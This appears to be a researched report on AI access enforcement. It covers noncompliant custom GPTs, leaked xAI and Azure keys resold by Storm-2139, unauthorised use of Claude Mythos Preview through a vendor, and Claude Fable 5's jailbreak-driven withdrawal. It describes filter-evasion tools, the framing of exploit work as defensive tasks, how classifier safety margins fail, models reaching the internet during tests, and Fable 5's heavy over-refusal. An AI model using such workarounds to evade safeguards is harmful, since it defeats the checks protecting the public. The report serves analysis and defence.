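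The failure rate was 98% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for those in the cybersecurity group. In La Capital's *Un estudio detectó que más de la mitad de los ChatGPT personalizados* (2026), co-author David Rodríguez says that some presented themselves as a virtual partner or kept up conversations designed to simulate a relationship. This is hard to excuse, since a search for "girlfriend" is enough to find candidates. The 98% may still be somewhat too high, because OpenAI's rule covers GPTs "dedicated to" romance, while the researchers counted any romantic role-play. A GPT for relationship advice could therefore fail by playing along once. The cybersecurity figure may be too low, because the search words included "code" and "coding", which probably brought in many ordinary programming assistants.

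Rodriguez and colleagues were also able to send the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT for 688 of the GPTs, and the plain GPT-4 model got the same verdict in 93% of cases. In 34 cases the custom GPT failed and GPT-4 passed, and in 14 the reverse happened. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs’ Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) warns that customisation can weaken a model's built-in defences, and some of the romantic GPTs had personas and advertising links that the plain model didn't produce. But most of the failures came from the underlying model. ChatGPT would write a student's essay on request anyway, so deleting a custom GPT that does this would achieve even less than deleting GODMODE GPT did.

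So the 58.7% is better evidence about enforcement than about how many unrestricted models the store contains. OpenAI's response to the researchers is stronger evidence still. Five days after they emailed examples and documentation, OpenAI thanked them and pointed them to a public form for reporting each GPT separately, which they considered unworkable for so many. After two more weeks, seven of the reported GPTs had gone, including some that offered sexual guidance to teenagers, simulated romantic partners or helped with criminal hacking. OpenAI may have removed fewer than seven, because builders can take down their own GPTs.

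Cost is a weak reason not to test GPTs this way. The researchers spent $10.06 on writing the requests and judging the answers for all 782 GPTs, or a little over a cent each. They estimated that having a human moderator spend five minutes on each GPT would cost about $1.25 per GPT. OpenAI would still need people to review what the software flagged, and a test this strict would flag hundreds of essay-writing GPTs along with the few worth worrying about.

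OpenAI has been lax about simpler rules as well. A GPT that sends data to an outside service must link to a privacy policy, but OpenAI does not review the linked page, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). In that study, the links for 92 of 109 outside domains led to a readable policy. One of the others was a placeholder address that the builder had never replaced. *Do No Harm?* (2026) looked at 170 medical GPTs that call outside services and found accessible policies for only 73, or 43%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts domains and the other counts GPTs. Software can detect dead links without judging what a GPT is for, and catching them is important for medical GPTs.

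OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and encouraging builders to move to plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps. Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) gives the date, although OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says arrangements may vary by subscription plan. Existing GPTs remain usable until they are retired, but become read-only once builders move them.

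## Exposed and stolen API keys at xAI and Microsoft, 2024–2025

Unlike Pliny and the Sora artists, who announced what they had done, someone who finds a stranger's API key has good reason to keep quiet, because the access lasts only until the owner or the provider notices. In one case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it took two months to notice the problem. At Microsoft, a group stole keys from several customers and resold the access. Both companies could disable a key almost immediately once someone had identified it and decided to disable it.

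### How keys get out

A programmer who uses a hosted model has to store the API key where the software can find it. Some write it directly into the code. Others put it in a settings file in the same folder, which is safe as long as the folder stays private. But programmers often publish whole folders on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, with the keys still in them. Thieves run software that searches public code for keys, as Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) explains, and may find one before its owner notices the mistake.

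The security company GitGuardian scans public code for passwords, API keys and similar credentials, which it calls secrets. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.28 million belonged to AI services, a rise of 81%. Some of that rise may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added many detectors for AI keys during the year and had previously labelled some of these secrets as generic. The company also sells products for managing secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers.

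AI coding assistants contributed to these leaks for a while. At the peak in August 2025, code that programmers wrote with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at about 2.4 times the rate of human-written code. By December the two rates were roughly equal.

Keys also leak from places the public can't see. More than a quarter of the incidents GitGuardian examined began in workplace tools such as Slack rather than in code. Malicious software can also collect keys directly from programmers' computers, as happened in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 affected machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have done little to protect it.

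Companies that use several AI providers often send all their requests through a gateway, a server that stores the keys for each provider. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, examine attacks in which intruders harvested credentials from exposed gateways. A single break-in can expose keys to several providers' models, and each provider then has to revoke its own keys.

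### What a thief gains

The most obvious gain from using someone else's key is free use of the model, since the provider bills the key's owner. Some people seem to want only that. Microsoft accuses seven people of using the service that resold its customers' access, but says three of them did not appear to make anything its rules prohibit.

A key can also come with settings that the public doesn't get. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, normally filters both requests and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Only customers whom Microsoft has approved can fully control these filters. Microsoft normally stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but some customers with confidential data can have abuse monitoring switched off, and Microsoft then stores none of theirs. Anyone who stole a key from such a customer would presumably get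 the same settings, so fewer filters would apply and Microsoft would be less likely to notice the misuse.

An exposed key may give access to unreleased models, which made the xAI exposures more serious than an ordinary billing problem.

### The first xAI key: two months

On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian's scanner found an xAI API key in a settings file that someone had published on GitHub. It automatically emailed the person who had uploaded the file, whose address ended in x.ai. The warning looked like the rest of the 2.5 million that GitGuardian sent in 2025, and nobody at the company looked any further at the time.

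Two months later Philippe Caturegli, of the security consultancy Seralys, found the key independently and wrote about it on LinkedIn. GitGuardian then checked the key and found that it still worked. The account had access to xAI's public Grok models, an apparently unreleased model called grok-2.5V, a research version, and private models with names such as "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04".

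KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, put the number of private or specially trained models at 60 or more. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told Krebs that some seemed to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. If so, the models might have revealed trade secrets, because language models can sometimes repeat their training data. But GitGuardian chose to report the key rather than query the models, and acknowledged that it could only speculate about their training data. Neither GitGuardian nor Krebs reported any misuse. The key did not expose the models' weights.

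GitGuardian had trouble finding where to report the problem to xAI. Many companies publish a file on their website, called security.txt, listing where to send security warnings. xAI had none, and the one on the website of X, Musk's social network, had expired in January 2024. After some hours of searching, GitGuardian wrote to a general safety address at 11 a.m. Eastern time on 30 April.

xAI replied 12 hours later and asked GitGuardian to submit the report again through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws. GitGuardian objected that this could add hours or days. A few hours after the reply, however, the page on GitHub disappeared and the key stopped working. xAI did not tell GitGuardian that it had acted.

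The key therefore worked for about 60 days after the first warning, but for less than a day after GitGuardian wrote to the company. This was mostly because the messages went to different recipients. An automatic email to one employee is easy to miss or mistake for spam, and GitGuardian couldn't make that employee act. Neither xAI nor the employee answered Krebs's questions, so it isn't known whether the employee read the email.

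### The second xAI key: deleted from view but still working

On 13 July 2025 Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), published a script on GitHub that contained another xAI key. According to a second report by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), GitGuardian was again the first to flag the leak. Caturegli found that the key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest created four days before the script was published.

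Caturegli emailed Elez, and the page with the key soon disappeared from GitHub. The key still worked when Krebs published his article on 14 July. Krebs did not report when xAI revoked it.

Deleting the page was sensible, but the key stayed valid, so anyone who had copied it could keep using it. Someone who publishes a key by mistake may feel that deleting the page settles the matter.

It is also unclear who should have revoked this key. Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies before joining the government, and Krebs did not explain how Elez got the key. If he had kept it from an earlier job, xAI should have cancelled it when he left. Krebs's July article describes the first leaker as a DOGE worker too, but his May article and GitGuardian's account both point to an xAI employee.

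Caturegli blamed the repeated exposure on "a broken security culture". Two incidents are weak evidence about a whole company, but the second is hard to excuse because xAI had had about ten weeks since the first to improve how it handled keys and warnings.

### Storm-2139: stolen keys as a business

In late July 2024, without a warning from outside, Microsoft discovered that people were using customers' API keys to generate images its rules prohibit. It investigated and concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Some of the credentials came from public websites where their owners had exposed them, but Microsoft could not establish how the thieves had obtained all of them. Microsoft's account starts with the discovery, so it is unclear how long the thieves had already had the keys.

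Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139, and its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote a simple program for making images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and server software that attached a stolen key to each user's request before passing it to Microsoft. Providers adapted these tools and sold access, often at several price levels, so users could make images without writing code or stealing a key themselves.

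The tools also helped users get around Microsoft's filters and could remove the hidden label that identifies an image as AI-generated. According to the complaint, the group produced thousands of harmful images. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented to them.

Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft revoked the group's access "upon discovery" and strengthened its safeguards. He doesn't say how many keys were involved. He also gives no date for the revocation, so it could have come anywhere from minutes to weeks after the discovery.

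It might have taken a while because Microsoft emails the customer when it confirms abuse on an account, and typically allows time to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or keeps happening. This is fair to a customer whose own users have misbehaved. But if the key is stolen, the customer may know nothing about the images, and the thief can keep using the key while Microsoft and the customer discuss the problem. Revoking the key without notice would stop the thief from using it, but would also cut off the customer.

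Revoking a key also does less damage to a reseller than to a lone thief, because a reseller with a stock of stolen keys can replace one that stops working, and the buyers may not notice. The group also did not depend entirely on Microsoft. The complaint describes versions of the intermediary software that worked with Google's cloud and several other companies' AI services. The trade publication teiss reports evidence that the group targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, whose keys Microsoft cannot revoke.

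### From revocation to the courts

Microsoft therefore went after the people and their equipment. It sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024), nearly five months after the discovery. The claims included unauthorised access to computers, trademark violations and racketeering. Microsoft also relied on copyright law, arguing that the software behind its service, including the filters, is a creative work and that the API keys control access to it.

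The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, and the group's members began to blame one another in online discussions. Some published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to inform on fellow members. One message described a server with more than 3,500 users and a chat group where Azure keys were for sale. Another, dated 11 January, accused a man called Drago of using and selling Azure access.

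If these messages were accurate, people were still trading Microsoft's keys almost six months after the company first found the problem. The senders were not neutral, and Microsoft suspected that several of them belonged to the group. Still, it would be odd for them to accuse a rival of selling something that no longer worked.

On 27 February 2025, Microsoft filed a proposed amended complaint that accused four named defendants of developing or running the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but did not name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason, but kept the right to refile them. The company said it was preparing to refer the case to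 prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

Little seems to have happened in public since then. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its crime unit's cases with entries up to June 2026, now calls the group FizzDogg and credits the legal action with cutting off its income. The entry mentions no arrests and no judgment. The list also reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two unrelated cases, so Microsoft does mention such results when it has them. A quick trial was never likely, because the four named defendants apparently live in four different countries outside the United States.

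The lawsuit took away a website and frightened at least some of the members, which revocation could not do. But it was far too slow to limit the harm from any particular key.

### How a code host can warn the provider

Automatic scanning shortens the first part of an exposure, before anyone responsible knows that the key is public. Many companies issue keys in a recognisable format, so software can find them in code. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 of these formats. GitHub checks public projects for them automatically and for free, but private projects generally need a paid plan.

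The best time to catch a key is before publication. GitHub's push protection can block an upload that contains one, although the programmer can override the block. If the key gets through, GitHub can alert the project's owner, as well as the company that issued the key if that company has joined GitHub's partner programme. The company can then look up the key and disable it, or contact the customer first.

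An alert to the issuer is much more useful than the email GitGuardian sent in March 2025, because the issuer can disable the key even if its owner doesn't respond. GitHub passes on the alert but doesn't control what the issuer does next.

Anthropic takes part in the programme and receives alerts from GitHub for five kinds of credential, including ordinary API keys, administrators' keys and the session identifiers that keep a user logged in. Amazon and Alibaba, which sell access to AI models through their cloud services, receive alerts for their main cloud access keys.

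GitHub recognises some key formats without alerting the issuer. When it finds an Amazon session token, for example, it warns the project's owner but not Amazon. Its coverage of AI keys is also fairly recent. In *Secret scanning expands default pattern support* (January 2025), GitHub announced that it had added formats for Azure OpenAI keys and Anthropic administrators' keys over the previous few months. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had by then known about the stolen Azure keys for almost half a year.

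Keys from younger AI companies remain much more likely to get past GitHub's push protection, according to GitGuardian, which found 113,000 newly exposed keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. Older key formats can also get through, because GitHub blocks only the most recent versions it can identify with confidence. Scanning GitHub would not find keys pasted into a work chat or stolen from a hacked server.

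### How long exposed keys stay valid

GitGuardian has repeatedly tested a group of secrets that it found exposed and working in 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025. Just over 64% still worked in January 2026, so anyone who had copied the secrets four years earlier could still have used most of them.

GitGuardian's headline describes 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022 as still valid, but the calculation includes only those that worked when the company first checked them. It may therefore leave out keys that their owners revoked within minutes. In the Shai-Hulud data, by contrast, GitGuardian could confirm that only about 11% of the secrets still worked. The 64% also covers every kind of secret, from database passwords to cloud credentials, and the rate for AI keys may be higher or lower.

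In repeated tests, around nine in ten of the leaked secrets that still worked in January 2025 were working a year later. Owners who haven't revoked an exposed key in its first few years seem unlikely to do so soon.

Owners leave exposed keys active partly out of neglect, but also because revoking them takes work. Before revoking a key, a careful owner has to find every program that uses it and supply a replacement, or some of those programs will stop working. This is harder when people have copied the key into several projects, or when the person who created it has moved to another job. A company with hundreds of alerts also has to decide which to handle first. GitHub can check whether some kinds of key still work, but only for paying teams that turn the feature on.

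Keys that expire automatically avoid much of this difficulty. Microsoft advises customers to replace their API keys regularly or use its managed login system instead. Many companies evidently don't keep up, since 60% of the problems GitGuardian flagged among users of one of its products involved secrets overdue for replacement. If xAI's first key had been set to expire after 30 days, it would have stopped working by 1 April 2025, a month before the company first replied to an email about it.

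## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The exposed xAI keys gave access to unreleased models by accident, but in April 2026 a small group on the chat service Discord went looking for one. The group found Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and reportedly started using it on the day the company announced it. No report suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could have cut off its access at any time, but the company apparently didn't know about that access until two weeks later.

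### Who was supposed to have access

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a computer just by connecting to it. Using the model this way took little expertise. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had complete, working attacks by morning.

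*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws. That makes it hard to agree with Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI and dismissed the warnings as "fear-based marketing".

Defenders can use the same ability to repair software before anyone attacks it. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations whose software many others rely on. It had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that roughly 40 more organisations would get access. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 50, but later news stories often gave it as 40, apparently by counting only the second group.

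The partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and testing their own systems. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It eventually wanted to offer models of this kind widely, but said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous answers. Until then, restricting access to approved users had to prevent much of the misuse that safety classifiers would block in a public model.

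David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the fifty partner organisations probably had access. Anthropic has given no count. The partners could reach the model through Anthropic's own API or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so there were several sets of accounts to track. Some US government bodies also had access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) names the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

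The published list of partners did not include the people who worked on the model for Anthropic. The company uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models, according to *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, an Agence France-Presse story in Daily Sabah. The Discord group gained access to the model through one of these vendors.

### Two weeks in April

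Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model's existence was already public because Fortune had found details of it in March in a database that Anthropic had left open. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

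The forum was a Discord channel for people who gather information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic, and the group used that person's access. The group worked out where to find Mythos Preview partly by guessing, with help from information that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training company. Tim Mackey, of the security company Black Duck, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had been "effectively a challenge" to people like these.

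Anthropic said the same day that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. This statement does not confirm that the access took place. Most of the well-known details come from Bloomberg's source, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment | Anthropic's statement |
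| Nothing indicated that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic's statement, made while it was still investigating |
| The group could use Mythos Preview | The source, with screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
| The group got in on 7 April and used the model regularly | The source |
| The group did not use the model for cyberattacks | The source |
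| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The source |

The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, since it would be hard to fake for a reporter who could ask questions, but it can't show what the group had done during the previous two weeks. The claim about other unreleased models is potentially more serious, because it would mean that the problem affected more than one model and perhaps began before 7 April. Anthropic's statement neither confirmed nor denied this claim.

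On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in Fortune that the group still had access. This is weak evidence that the access continued after 21 April, because the article attributes the claim to Bloomberg and Anthropic had not immediately answered Fortune's questions. Anthropic may have cut off access as soon as Bloomberg contacted it, or it may have needed several more days.

### Why the access lasted

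According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The members reportedly described themselves as curious. This may well be true, but the source was presumably close to the group and had good reason to make its behaviour sound innocent. One member could also have done something worse without telling the others. Anthropic's records of the group's requests, if it kept them, would be much better evidence, but it has published no findings from them.

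SiliconANGLE adds that the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that it would not be detected. If so, the plan worked, because a classifier that looks for cyberattacks would not flag a request for a simple website, even from an unauthorised user. To catch the group, Anthropic would have had to check whether each account was authorised to use Mythos Preview.

It is unclear why such a check didn't stop the group. The more likely of two explanations is that the vendor's accounts could reach more models than the vendor's work required, and that Anthropic was relying on people not knowing where to look. The other is that the contractor's employee had permission to use Mythos Preview and the failure lay mainly in sharing that access with friends, but then it is odd that the group had to guess where the model was. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*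 (2026), a briefing from a security advisory firm, describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known.

The Next Web calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance. This slightly understates Anthropic's responsibility, because even if a vendor is careless with its employees' logins, Anthropic decides which models those logins can open. The vendor's identity is not public, so outsiders can't judge how well it protected its accounts. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* quotes an Australian newspaper saying it was not clear which company was involved.

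Both of the OpenAI cases from 2024 ended within hours because the people responsible advertised what they had done. The Discord group used the model for two weeks before telling its story to a reporter. Anthropic had the technical means to end the access on the first day, but it hadn't noticed the group. The public learned of the problem from Bloomberg rather than from the company. Anthropic may have known a little earlier than its statement suggests, but the statement's reference to "a report" points to a tip from outside.

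### Whether a leak was bound to happen

Lindner, who has worked in security for 25 years, told Quiroz-Gutierrez, "It was bound to happen." He said every new member of the programme made it more likely that the model would reach someone who shouldn't have it.

The arithmetic supports him. If 2,000 people can use a restricted model, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in within a year, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 8,000 people it is over 99.9%. Nobody knows the real chances. Careful vetting would lower them, but it would have to lower them a great deal to make a leak unlikely among so many people.

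Lindner was thinking mainly of the partner companies, whereas the group got in through one of Anthropic's contractors. If anything, this strengthens his case, because more people could let someone in than the list of partners suggested. He also said that if a "random Discord online forum" had got in, China already had too. The first part of his argument doesn't establish this, because a state has better hackers than a Discord group but doesn't necessarily have a contact at the right contractor. He offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion.

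Even if some unauthorised access was inevitable, it did not have to last two weeks. How often outsiders get in depends largely on how many people have access. A company can shorten the time they stay by checking more closely who uses the model, without removing anyone from the programme.

### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic does not appear to have published a report on the incident. In late April, VKTR, a technology site, noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether its access had been revoked, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not seem to have answered these questions since. It had some reason to keep quiet, because it was suing the US Defense Department at the time for designating it a supply-chain risk, and The Next Web pointed out that the incident undermined its argument that it rigorously controls access to its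 strongest models.

Anthropic expanded the programme after the April incident. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. The announcement doesn't list the requirements or mention the incident, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had tightened them. The requirements applied to the new partners, whereas the group in the April incident had gained access through a vendor.

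By Lindner's reasoning, quadrupling the number of organisations with access raised the risk of unauthorised use. Anthropic defends the expansion by arguing that secrecy would not have lasted anyway. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this kind within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, and the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On this view, an occasional intruder is an acceptable risk if defenders can repair enough software in the meantime. That is reasonable when the intruder builds websites, but it looks much worse if the intruder is quietly collecting flaws in the same software, because they would still know about those flaws after losing access.

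In October 2026, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a larger scheme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the level that fits their work. But the scheme is for customers, and Anthropic hasn't said what it changed after the April incident for the vendor involved or for vendors in general.

The clearest published change for vendors followed a different problem, in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such tests, all built by the same outside partner. Anthropic asked outside evaluators to seal off their test environments and keep API keys outside them, which should make it harder for a model to get out but would do little about an employee who shares a login.

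Anthropic noticed a later intrusion much sooner. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October, researchers at a company called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached sales, personnel and IT data, but Anthropic said they had not reached the model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026), a news summary, adds that Anthropic said its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. The intrusion suggests that outside suppliers were still a weak point six months after the Discord group got in. It doesn't prove that Anthropic had become better at spotting misuse of its models, because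 the two cases involved different systems.

This kind of monitoring does not help when the dispute is over who should have access. By June, US officials had become worried about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic itself had given access to Mythos, according to an article on the website of US Rep. Liccardo's office.

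## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took it offline on the night of Friday 12 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got past some of the model's safeguards, though nobody had stolen a key or copied the weights. The US government responded with export controls, the licensing rules that normally apply to sending sensitive technology abroad. The controls also covered Mythos 5, the less restricted version that Anthropic gave to approved partners.

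| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials demand that Anthropic take both models down within 90 minutes, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
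| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government allows selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The shutdown was quick, but Anthropic carried it out under threat of prosecution and argued that the jailbreak did not justify it.

### Why Fable 5 refused so much

Since Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, its safety depended heavily on its classifiers. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its safeguards.

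Anthropic wants Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block ransomware, sabotage of water systems and other uses that help attackers far more than defenders. It also wants them to block some work that security professionals do legitimately, such as writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system), until it has better ways to limit that work to trustworthy users. Anthropic considers finding flaws that other models can already find low-risk and would like to allow much of it. It doesn't intend to block ordinary debugging.

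Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and requests become harmful at 60. If Anthropic blocks everything above 60, a jailbreak that makes requests look 20 points safer lets through harmful requests with true scores of up to 80. If it blocks everything above 30, the same jailbreak lets through only requests with true scores of up to 50, which are harmless. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 40 points would still let some harmful requests through, so the margin defends only against weak jailbreaks.

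The wide margin annoyed security professionals, who joked about Fable 5's refusals on launch day. It also made a dispute about jailbreaks more likely, because anyone who gets the model to do something it has just refused can reasonably say they bypassed a safeguard, even if Anthropic would have preferred to allow the request.

Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services, according to CMOtech UK. Staff need stored conversations to study a jailbreak or trace an attack across many requests. Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data, but the rule was still unwelcome to businesses that want their AI provider to store nothing, and the company admitted that it carried "real costs". According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic offered large customers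 new safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 in September. The company said these would protect customers as well as storing nothing would, while still letting it police misuse.

Both Anthropic and the US government had reason to expect a jailbreak. US and British officials had tested Fable 5 before its release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, more autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's safety document. The US government did not object to the launch, according to people close to the company.

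### A phone call from Amazon

Amazon told Anthropic about its finding first. The White House learned of it partly by chance, according to *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune by Herrera and Nolan (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

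At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). What they reported is not public, so most of the debate has been about Amazon's findings.

Senior officials met on Friday morning. A White House official later said they had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about the findings and felt they had "proof". The officials then called Anthropic.

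### How long Anthropic had to comply

The commonly cited 90-minute deadline came with a phone call rather than the legal order. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat they didn't describe. The deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., while the models were still online.

The order itself arrived almost three hours later and took effect immediately. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, conflates the two when it says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order.

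Officials describe the afternoon differently. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official says the government imposed the controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the government had simply announced a deadline. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been at a wellness retreat when officials first tried to reach him, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false".

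More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the order, and Amodei spoke to officials three times that day. According to the officials, he asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the models. Anthropic therefore probably had a chance to pull them voluntarily, but it would have had to act on very little evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally.

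Users kept their access for more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. Disabling a model's name on a server takes much less time, so much of the delay probably came from further talks and from working out what the order required.

The government told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export", so the rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, although the government had not strictly ordered a shutdown. Its other models stayed online, which gave customers a weaker substitute.

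O'Brien and colleagues recommend a list of approved users for emergencies. Mythos 5 already had such a list, but it did not help here because it listed organisations, which employ foreign nationals too.

### What the jailbreak unlocked

Anthropic sent the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, for her opinion. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with flaws that were publicly known or planted for the test. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work as an ordinary defensive task. They still needed several manual steps to get test scripts from it. Moussouris considers this kind of help the most useful thing an AI model can do for defenders and doesn't think it counts as a bypass.

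Anthropic mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" in its initial statement. Its fuller account on 30 June added that Fable 5 had once produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The initial omission was significant because exploit code is closer to an attack than a list of flaws is.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep attackers from getting anything in the Amazon report, because other models could produce it too.

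This is Anthropic's best argument, but the comparison covers only what the researchers obtained. It doesn't show what a more persistent attacker might have got from the same technique, and Fable 5 is far more capable than Haiku. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Nothing published about the Amazon report supports this. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and tell it to find every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

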